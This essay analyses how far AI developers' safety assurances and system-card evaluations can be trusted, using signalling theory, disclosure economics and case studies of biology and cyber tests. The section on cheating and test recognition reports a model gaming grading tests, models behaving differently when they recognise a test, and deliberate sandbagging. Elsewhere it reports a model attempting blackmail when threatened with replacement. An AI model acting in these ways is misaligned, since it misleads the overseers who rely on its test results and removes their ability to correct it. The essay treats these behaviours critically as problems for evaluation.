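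Comparisons can be more credible than verdicts. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it is, so the buyer would have no reason to believe "this one is excellent". But the seller also has no reason to lie about which of the two is better. Once the buyer knows, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Similarly, a developer that wants to release its model regardless may still be believable when it writes that it is more worried about its cyber safeguards than its biology safeguards. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, because even a slight preference for one answer could change what the seller says.

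Developers tend to judge models against their own frameworks, which affects how much outsiders can learn from their assurances. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, studies speakers who report against a standard that only they can see, such as an auditor with an internal score or an institution with its own criteria. These speakers have a reason not to depart from that standard. This can make their reports more informative than cheap talk, but it can also pull them towards a standard that is unreliable. A safety team may find it hard to sign a verdict that contradicts its internal scoring. Outsiders then learn something about the scoring from the verdict, but how much they learn about the danger depends on how good the scoring is.

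### Signals that are harder to fake

A safe developer has reason to dislike assurances that any company can make, because readers will discount its true ones along with everyone else's false ones. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that developers, governments and their competitors would all gain if a company could show that its systems are not a significant danger to others. They all need evidence that a careless company could not easily copy.

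The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of how this can work in his 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, employers cannot see which workers are able. An able worker produces 2 and a less able one produces 1. Each unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. If the requirement is 1.5 units, qualifying costs the able worker 0.75 and the less able worker 1.5. Only the able worker studies, so employers can tell the two apart even if the education taught nothing.

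For safety assurances, the condition becomes:

cost of the signal to a safe developer < benefit of being believed < cost of the signal to an unsafe developer

Even a gesture that takes a lot of work is weak evidence of safety if it is no harder for the developer of an unsafe model. A 300-page system card takes about as much work to write for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, so a reader can learn little from its length. Letting outsiders attack the model for a month is stronger evidence. It may take the same staff time for either model, but the developer of an unsafe one runs a much greater risk that someone will find the problem. Legal penalties for false statements can also make an assurance riskier for that developer.

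CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to keep its word. That is slightly different from Spence's account, where the sender pays for the signal itself. CSET describes four kinds:

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's examples |
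|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Promises to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing; large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, after the commitment | Continuing verification; tools to account for chip use |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover them | Investment in more interpretable models |

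Safety frameworks are meant to constrain the companies that adopt them, but they can do so only if outsiders can tell when a company breaks its word. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newest frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". A promise to pause at a "severe" level of risk constrains a company very little if the company itself decides what counts as severe.

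One of the three case studies in CSET's report covers how companies released large language models. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable product, and the case study treats this delay as a costly signal. By waiting, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the kind of rushed competition that followed ChatGPT.

A delay tells outsiders more about a company's caution if waiting costs careless companies more than careful ones. Suppose waiting three months costs any company $300 million in lost sales. A careful company values the extra time for testing at $250 million because it wants to avoid an accident, so its net cost is $50 million. A careless company values the time at only $50 million, so its net cost is $250 million. If a reputation for caution is worth $100 million, only the careful company will wait.

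In this example, a delay is evidence that the company is careful, but not that the model is safe, because a careful company may well wait longest with its most dangerous model. A reader should therefore lower the estimate of r for that company's later assurances, and may even have reason to raise the prior that the delayed model is dangerous.

The costs can also be very different from what they seem. A company that is short of computing power and could not have served many customers anyway gives up little by waiting. CSET itself warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional. An outsider who doesn't know the reason for a delay can easily mistake a shortage of chips for restraint.

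### Reputation and the temptation to cash in

A company that publishes assurances year after year has another reason to be truthful. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, describes listeners who are unsure of a speaker's motives and can judge only by what the speaker does. A speaker then benefits from providing accurate information for a while, because listeners will be more likely to believe what the speaker says later. But in some situations, the speaker gains by using that reputation to mislead them.

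Suppose a false assurance would bring a company an extra $1 billion by letting it release a model early, and exposure would cost it $4 billion in lost trust. Lying is profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below 25%. The company would be foolish to lie about something outsiders can test in an afternoon, but the risk to its reputation gives readers much less reason to trust a claim about internal tests that nobody else can repeat.

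The calculation also changes with the stakes. If the company expects one model to decide who leads the industry, the gain from releasing it early might be $10 billion, and a loss of $4 billion would not deter it even if exposure were certain. A company that plans to deceive at such a moment has good reason to be accurate until then, so a record of accurate statements about minor releases is weaker evidence about a major one than it looks. It is still some evidence, since a company that lied about minor releases would probably lie about major ones too.

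Reputation affects r much more than m. A developer whose tests miss a problem can be sincerely wrong for years without anyone finding out, and its reputation would then reflect luck as much as accuracy.

### Why silence should count as bad news

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer can write whatever it likes. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts that approach with another, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in separate 1981 papers. In their approach, listeners can verify information, so the speaker can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it. This fits some of a system card's contents, such as a score on a test that others can repeat.

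Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that if anyone can verify a published safety grade, readers can treat silence as the worst grade. Suppose companies grade their models' safety from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each grade is equally common. If every company stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 3, so a company with a 5 would publish. Readers would then know that the silent companies had at most a 4, with an average of 2.5, so those with a 4 would publish too. The same reasoning applies to the 3s and then the 2s, until only the companies with a 1 have no reason to publish.

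If this always worked, regulators would not need to require disclosure. Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983 that one obstacle is that disclosure can be costly. Suppose a company loses the equivalent of one grade by publishing. A company with a 2 would be left with 1 if it published and 1.5 if it stayed silent alongside the 1s, so it stays silent. Silence then still suggests bad news, but not necessarily the worst grade.

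AI developers do have reasons to withhold details, and some are legitimate. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that overly detailed disclosures could help people misuse AI. Many supported sharing general findings widely and giving the details only to trusted technical bodies. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory study of how developers should release models with both helpful and harmful uses, discusses a similar problem with software flaws. Publishing a fix protects only the people who install it, while attackers can study the announcement to work out the flaw.

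The workshop participants also worried about consequences that have less to do with safety, such as the legal claims or damage to its reputation that a developer may face if it discloses a risk before it has a remedy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that without protection from these, developers and others may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. The public cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding a recipe for a weapon or an embarrassing result, but a confidential reviewer could.

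In 1985, Ronald Dye described a different obstacle, which is that readers may not know whether a company has any information to disclose. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models are past the threshold. Suppose companies run a perfect test on half of the 1,000. They publish the 400 good results and withhold the 100 bad ones. They also have nothing to publish about the 500 untested models, 100 of which are past the threshold. When a company is silent about a model, there is then a 200 in 600 chance, or 33%, that the model is past the threshold, whether or not the company knows it.

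If companies test 90% of models, the figure rises to 71%, and if they test all of them, it rises to 100%. Silence therefore becomes more damning as testing becomes more common, and a company can benefit from keeping readers unsure whether it ran a test. When three Chinese developers' documents did not mention tests for cyberattacks, a reader could not tell whether the companies had skipped the tests or disliked the results. Neither explanation is reassuring, but they call for different estimates. Asking a company whether it ran a test can be useful, because a refusal to answer is harder to explain innocently than a missing paragraph.

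People do not always draw the right conclusion from silence, even in a simple laboratory game. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing. How much senders withheld closely followed what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were right.

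With the five grades, this mistake can double a reader's estimate. If companies with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet, the right estimate for a silent company is 1.5, but a reader who makes no allowance for silence would assume 3. A reader who makes some allowance, but not enough, would estimate something in between, and companies with a 2 would still be better off keeping quiet.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion in players who did not get repeated feedback, which in an experiment can show a player within minutes what a sender was hiding. Readers of system cards are in much the same position as those players, because the public may never learn what a developer left out of a card. The finding comes from a simple game with small stakes, and a professional analyst may do better than the average player. But it gives readers a reason to list, before they open a card, the tests they would expect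 to see, so that they notice what is missing.

A company can disclose all its bad results and still draw less attention to them. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card reported that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The model had also become worse at handling self-harm risks. The researchers objected that the card reported these declines quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and described the problem as common among the leading developers.

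The researchers could criticise Anthropic only because it had disclosed the results. But for someone who reads only the summary, a bad result deep inside a 319-page document is nearly the same as one the company never published. If the summary does not mention a danger, that reader should infer no more than if the company had said nothing about it, and should look it up in the body of the card.

### Whether alarm can be advertising

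If a company can easily offer reassurance, it seems more believable when it admits to a problem. Admitting that a model has crossed a threshold may bring extra security work, delays and unwelcome attention from governments, so by Spence's condition it looks like something nobody would do without good reason.

One objection is that some alarming statements also flatter the developer. A developer that writes "Our model is dangerously good at breaking into computers" is also telling customers and investors that its model is very good with computers. A company with an ordinary model might be tempted to write the same thing.

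Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, on 7 April 2026 the company published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public, because it had concluded that the model's cybersecurity abilities made a broad release irresponsible. Instead, it gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less careful developers had similar models.

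The announcement was good publicity, whatever the motive. But a company with a weak model would have struggled to copy it, because its partners would soon have discovered that the model could not do what the company claimed. Giving partners access was therefore a fairly strong signal that the capability was real. It was a weaker signal of caution, because although Anthropic gave up sales to the general public, it kept its relationships with large partners and gained a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell. How much it lost would depend on how many customers it could have served.

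The restricted release may also have helped defenders directly. In the situation that *The Oracle's Gambit* studies, defenders have a head start only while they have the newest model and attackers are still a generation behind. A company that cares about preventing attacks would value that head start, while one that wanted only publicity could have made the same announcement and sold the model immediately. Anthropic's choice is therefore some evidence of caution, though an outsider cannot easily say how much.

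If alarm does attract customers, the effect on the likelihood ratio may surprise critics. If a developer's tests miss 30% of dangerous models and it reports 40% of those it catches as safe, q is 0.58. With the usual prior of 20% and false alarms for 5% of harmless models, the chance that a model is dangerous is 13% after a reassuring sentence and 68% after a warning.

Now suppose warnings become good for business. The developer no longer has any reason to hide a dangerous model, so r falls to zero, but it exaggerates more often and raises false alarms about 20% of harmless models. Its warnings become less believable, and leave only a 47% chance that the model is dangerous. After a reassurance, the chance is 8.6%. The reassurance is more believable than before because the developer gave up the publicity that claiming a dangerous capability would have brought.

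The advertising explanation only applies to dangers that are also selling points, such as skill at finding software flaws, which defenders will pay for. It is much less plausible when a company admits that its model deceives users, ignores their instructions or has weaker safeguards than before, because these make the product worse.

Such admissions can hurt a developer even when its rivals have the same problem. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 would attempt blackmail in a test constructed to threaten it with replacement and leave it few other options. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, describes how people spread the finding out of context, as though the company had designed or endorsed the behaviour. He thinks OpenAI's o3 would do the same with far less provocation, but that Anthropic had taken the trouble to look for the problem and publish it.

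Other companies may learn from that reaction to stop looking or to keep quiet, which would raise m or r across the industry. Readers can make this less likely by comparing an admission with what rivals have reported about the same behaviour. If the rivals have published nothing, that is no reason to think their models behave any better.

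## Checking whether the test could have returned bad news

Nobody can directly measure how often a developer's tests miss dangerous models (the miss rate, m), because that would require a set of models already known to be dangerous. But a reader can roughly estimate it by asking what a dangerous model would have scored on the same test under the same conditions.

### Tests that a dangerous model would pass

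A rule-out test has to be easier than causing the harm it stands for. Any model that can guide a beginner through making a virus should also be able to answer textbook questions about viruses, so a model that can't answer them is very probably harmless. If 95% of dangerous models would pass such a test, m is 5%. If the test is so hard that only 40% of them would pass, m is 60%. A developer who wants a reassuring result can therefore get one by making the test harder, although most readers would take a hard test as a sign of rigour.

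In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), Luca Righetti describes a "weird one-directionality" in easy tests, where a model that fails is probably safe but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. He illustrates this with a series of biology tests. By 2024, models could answer difficult biology questions as well as PhD students given an hour per question and internet access. That did not show that a model could help with an experiment that had gone wrong, so the next step was to test troubleshooting, where models were still well below PhD level. Even a model that passed that test might be unable to teach someone with no lab experience.

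As models pass the old tests, developers have made harder ones. Righetti worried that they would run out of tests before anyone agreed on a result alarming enough to justify costly precautions. Harder tests also provide weaker evidence of safety when models fail them. Failing the textbook quiz was strong evidence, but even a dangerous model might fail the much harder test that replaced it.

A test is saturated when models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer distinguish between them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at eight developers and found that most of the published biology tests had saturated quickly. They consider poor scores a good sign and high scores "highly ambiguous".

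Saturation can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required picking every correct answer and no wrong ones. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that o3 scored 44% on this version and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

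### How a capable model can get a low score

Even a well-chosen test can miss a dangerous model if it doesn't draw out the model's full abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on one group of the cybersecurity tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta's format required a bare answer, with no room for reasoning. When Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google, let the same model reason and gave it suitable tools, it scored 71% with one attempt at each task and 100% with ten.

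The extra attempts explain little of this. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's version, ten attempts raised the score only from 2% to 12%. Small changes to the instructions also mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% with the new tools and twenty attempts, then as much as 72% after the researchers added one sentence describing the task.

Meta concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity. Glazunov and Brand did not think GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous either, and wrote that such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to working researchers. Meta's conclusion may well have been right, but its 5% result was not evidence for it.

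Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collected this and other cases. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for one version of its Claude Sonnet model and 0.24 for the next. METR had previously got 0.51 from the older version. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but, according to Stein-Perlman, did not explain why. If weaker elicitation was the reason, it affected the score far more than the model upgrade did.

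Google DeepMind changed one of its own results even more. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Whether to count one attempt or several depends on how much the user loses when an attempt fails. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time. The 65% is closer to the model's real usefulness if the user can easily check which attempt worked, as with most software, while the 10% is closer if each failure wastes a month in a laboratory. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts on its AI research tasks because it expected that a model that passed 10% of the time could easily be improved. Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic and OpenAI were both reporting single attempts in 2025.

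A developer can have good reasons to count single attempts. OpenAI averages single attempts on a test of attacks on web applications because it wants to know how consistent the model is, and because an attacker who needs many tries is easier to detect. A reader should be more suspicious when a developer gives no reason, or when it counts single attempts on tests where it wants low scores and several attempts on the tests it advertises.

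Small samples are another source of false comfort. Medical researchers have long had to deal with trials in which nobody suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, recommends the rule of three: if an event did not happen in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. The rule comes from asking how high the rate p could be before a run of n failures became a one-in-twenty fluke:

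(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%. By the calculation above, an attacker who could make ten attempts might then succeed more often than not.

A result of zero is even weaker evidence when there are fewer trials. Irregular ran nine challenges from its hardest category on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model solved none. If those nine were a random sample of such challenges, Sol could still solve up to 28% of them. The medical guide also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. That question comes first here as well, because even thousands of failures under Meta's original format would have given a precise estimate of the wrong number.

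Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that no test can set an upper bound on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was good enough. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, where testers only need to find more of what the model can do than an attacker would.

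Developers have some advantages in that contest. They can test copies that never refuse and train a copy specifically for the dangerous task. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model's weights or if they publish them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably beat amateurs but perhaps not a government, and they doubted that the tests of 2024 were good enough to beat even amateurs. So m is lower for "this model will not help amateurs" than for "this model will not help anyone", even if both claims rest on the same tests.

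### What the 2025 reports left out

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in June 2025 was that the companies did not explain why their results showed safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Of the four biology tests it reported for o3, one was close to saturation, and on the other three the model matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI did not say why it thought o3 had not yet reached that point, or what score would have changed its mind.

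Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues looked up the human scores and found the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Google's explanation was that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages of making a weapon, which none of the six tests measured directly.

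Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need its stricter biology safeguards, partly because the model was weaker than Claude Opus 4. Stein-Perlman objected that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. He also called two of Anthropic's cut-offs absurd. Ho and Berg questioned one of these, which came from a trial of planning a biological attack. Anthropic set the cut-off for significant extra risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the cut-off would be 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic did not give the range.

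The cybersecurity sections had similar gaps. An OpenAI model solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges, but OpenAI did not say what score would be too high. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better on three simulated networks than its predecessor, which had already beaten two of them, but it did not give a score. Google DeepMind's results were low enough to suggest safety, but it did not give its cut-offs either.

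Anthropic also changed how it treated one set of biology questions. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, it declared the set saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For Claude 4, it reported that its models scored below the cut-off on the same set, without mentioning the earlier warning.

One reader defended the high cut-offs in a comment on Stein-Perlman's essay, arguing that the tests are so unlike real work that only extraordinary scores should cause worry. That could be true, and a company that believes it could state it in writing. The company would then have to accept that low scores are weak evidence too, because tests so unlike real work cannot rule out much.

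OpenAI has since fixed several of these faults. In the GPT-5.6 card, it gives a cut-off for each biology test and explains where the number came from. It runs SecureBio's virology questions in the harder format that SecureBio recommends. It also reports one score with refusals counted as correct and warns that two tests may be saturated. For many tests, it shows how scores change as the model uses more computing power, so readers can see whether still more would have helped. Meta addressed another earlier complaint by testing a copy of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training.

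### The biology results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI calls its cut-offs "indicative thresholds" because passing one does not automatically put a model at that level. For each of the seven tests, the table gives the best score among the three GPT-5.6 models, or Sol's result where OpenAI singles out Sol.

| Level and test | Score | Cut-off | Where the cut-off comes from | Exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: virology troubleshooting | 55.5% (Sol) | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | Yes |
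| High: ProtocolQA, fixing published lab procedures | 43.5% (Sol) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | No |
| High: hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 84.1% (Terra, refusals counted as correct) | 80% | Experts' most common answers | Yes |
| High: TroubleshootingBench, fixing unpublished procedures | 48.0% (Sol) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | Yes |
| Critical: predicting how well virus shells assemble | 0.529 (Sol) | 0.600 | Expert guidance, preliminary | No |
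| Critical: predicting which proteins bind | Below 30% (Sol) | 30% | Survey of 20 experts and OpenAI's own specialists | No |
| Critical: designing DNA sequences | Below 90% (Sol) | 90% wins over a free design tool | Survey of 20 experts and OpenAI's own specialists | No |

A model that exceeds a High cut-off has done better on a written test than most of the experts who took it. As a precaution, OpenAI treats such models as High, but it does not claim that they can make a novice dangerous. It adds that laboratory studies with real people might change that classification.

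In the upper half of the table, Sol did better than most experts at fixing unpublished procedures but worse than many of them at fixing well-known published ones. This is odd, because the published ones ought to be easier for a model trained on most of the published literature. The questions, the grading or the particular experts may explain the result. Whatever the reason, three other tests contradicted it, but a developer that had run only ProtocolQA could have honestly reported that its best model was below expert level.

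Because OpenAI chose the more cautious verdict for High, errors in those four tests do limited harm. If the tests overstate the danger, OpenAI applies some unnecessary safeguards. Its reassuring conclusion, that the models are not Critical, is based partly on the other three tests, along with outside testing and experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the models.

It is harder to say what those three cut-offs establish. A rule-out test needs a bar low enough that a dangerous model would almost certainly clear it. The DNA test's bar is high, and a model that beat the free tool on 85% of the tasks would still count as below the cut-off. Because the tool is simple and widely available, OpenAI expects a real change in what people can do only when a model beats the tool nearly every time. This makes sense as a rule for when to become alarmed, but a dangerous model could still score below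 the cut-off.

The protein test comes closer to a rule-out. Each question has five candidates and one right answer, so random guessing would score 20%, only ten percentage points below the cut-off. OpenAI later found that some versions of a model had guessed there was one right answer, but this does little to weaken the result, since such a hint would raise the score.

On the virus-shell test, Sol scored about three-quarters of the way from a simple, freely available model (0.288) to the cut-off (0.600). Its score was almost identical to the 0.528 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol may be no better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of problem, or the set-up may have held both models back. Readers could tell which explanation is right if OpenAI reported how the model scored on that test when given better tools or more time.

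Three low scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. If each test had a 40% chance of missing a dangerous model and the misses were independent, all three would miss it only 6.4% of the time. But a single cause, such as poor prompting, could lower all three scores, and then the combined miss rate would be closer to 40%. All three tests also depend on OpenAI's hypothesis that designing new pathogens is the main obstacle at the Critical level. If the main obstacle is something else, a dangerous model might score low on all three.

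In SecureBio's separate tests, GPT-5.6 scored 53.5% on the virology questions, close to OpenAI's 55.5%, so that result seems reliable. SecureBio also concluded that the model could give substantial help to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though it had important weaknesses in judgment. OpenAI says that none of the models "need to be treated as Critical". The evidence supports that wording better than it would support a flat claim that the models can't do what the Critical definition describes.

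### When the model cheats or recognises the test

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret grading tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

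| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

None of the three ways to score cheating is satisfactory. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative.

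METR, whose post OpenAI had the right to review, does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not at OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. A company that published only the 11.3-hour figure would have been following METR's standard method, but its readers would not have known how fragile the number was.

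Cheating leaves traces, but it is harder to deal with a model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. Testers assume that a model's behaviour in tests is a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere, and that assumption fails if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at its usual rate in the rest. The testers will see it misbehave 1% of the time. Running ten times as many tests will make them more confident in the 1% figure without bringing it any closer to 5%.

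The same thing can happen with tests of capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model might deliberately do badly on a hacking test so that its developer chooses weaker security. Developers can try to prevent this by training a copy of the model on correct examples of the task, which should bring out an ability the model is holding back. But this does not work for kinds of attack that no human has thought of, because developers have no examples of them to train on.

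OpenAI had another model read Sol's written reasoning for signs of metagaming, its term for reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored. On a set of tests, Sol did this more than GPT-5.5. The rate was particularly high on impossible coding tasks and very low when Sol was given real past conversations and wrote the final reply. Results from these replays therefore deserve more trust than results from artificial puzzles, at least for behaviour that shows up in ordinary conversations.

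Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. OpenAI notes that a model may also be careless because it believes it is in a toy environment where nothing matters. This kind of monitoring catches only the reasoning a model writes down, so if it detects less metagaming as training goes on, the model may be doing less of it or just writing less of it down.

METR takes Sol's bad behaviour as a sign that OpenAI would also notice something worse. The cheating and some attempts to conceal misconduct were fairly obvious, and OpenAI found incidents during internal use and told METR about them. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean result from such a model would reassure a reader only if the developer could also show that its monitoring still worked, for example by planting some misbehaviour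 and checking that the monitors caught it.

### Novices in a real laboratory

All the biology tests above are proxies in which a model answers written questions. Righetti's 2024 essay proposed a "gold standard" test that would give non-experts money and a laboratory, let half of them use AI, and see whether they could make a relatively harmless virus. In the summer of 2025, a team that included Righetti ran a test close to this, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

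The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together simulated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

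Other measures were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

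A company could accurately write that the largest trial of its kind found no significant effect. How much that tells a reader depends on how likely the trial was to detect a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated afterwards that the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and about a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

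Even so, the trial gives reason not to treat test scores as a direct measure of danger. By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions, yet novices with AI did not do dramatically better in the trial than those without it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write such questions in technical language that a novice would not know how to use. A novice also may not notice when the model is wrong. In the task of choosing pieces of DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

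The trial could also understate the danger. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. More skilful or determined users might have got more out of the same models. The models are also well over a year old, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. On the other hand, they gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

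A high score on a written test may greatly exaggerate what a beginner can do with the model, and a badly run test may produce a low score that hides what an expert can do with it. Whether a reader should adjust a score up or down therefore depends on who would be using the model, and for what.

### What a report needs for an estimate of m

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, written with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover only how well a developer reports its tests. A company could meet all of them and still have run poor tests, but readers would be able to see that the tests were poor.

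The most useful criterion for estimating m is that the developer should state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a rule-out test in a form that an outsider can check. A developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates on an easy multiple-choice test, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to more testing.

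The standard also asks developers to describe the elicitation in detail, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and limits on computing power. They should say which safeguards were on and how often the model refused. They should give the number of questions, a sample question, the uncertainty in each score and human experts' results, and describe those experts well enough for readers to judge whether the comparison is fair. They should also state what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation.

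Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. At least one of the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria they compared, if only in part. None gave a sample question, full details of the elicitation, or the evidence that would have overturned the conclusion. A reader most needs the last two for m.

With that information, a reader can put together a rough estimate. Let a be the chance that a dangerous model would fall below the cut-off even at its best, b the chance that weak elicitation would hide the ability, and c the chance that the model would recognise the test and hold back. If the three are independent:

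m = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

Suppose a reader studies a detailed report and settles on 10%, 20% and 5%, which makes m about 32%. With no misreporting and the same false-alarm rate as before, the reassuring sentence lowers the usual prior of 20% to 7.7%. If the developer had run the same tests but left out of the report how it elicited the model's performance, a cautious reader might raise b from 20% to 50%. That would raise m to 57%, and the sentence would lower the prior only to 13%.

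## Comparing the wording with earlier reports

A developer's previous system card may include details that the latest one leaves out, such as a test or a warning. Someone who reads only the latest card won't notice that they are missing.

Investors face the same problem with company reports, which also repeat much of their text from year to year. Researchers have compared tens of thousands of these reports and, unlike readers of system cards, they can look up what happened to the companies afterwards.

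### What studies of company reports have found

Companies listed on American stock markets file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. It contains the company's accounts, a list of risks, and a section known as the MD&A, in which managers discuss the results.

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (2017) covers about 76,000 10-K reports, which 10,452 firms filed between 1996 and 2013. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across all firms that year. They counted it as "sticky" if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same firm's previous report. In the median report, 29% of the words were in boilerplate sentences and 67% were in sticky ones.

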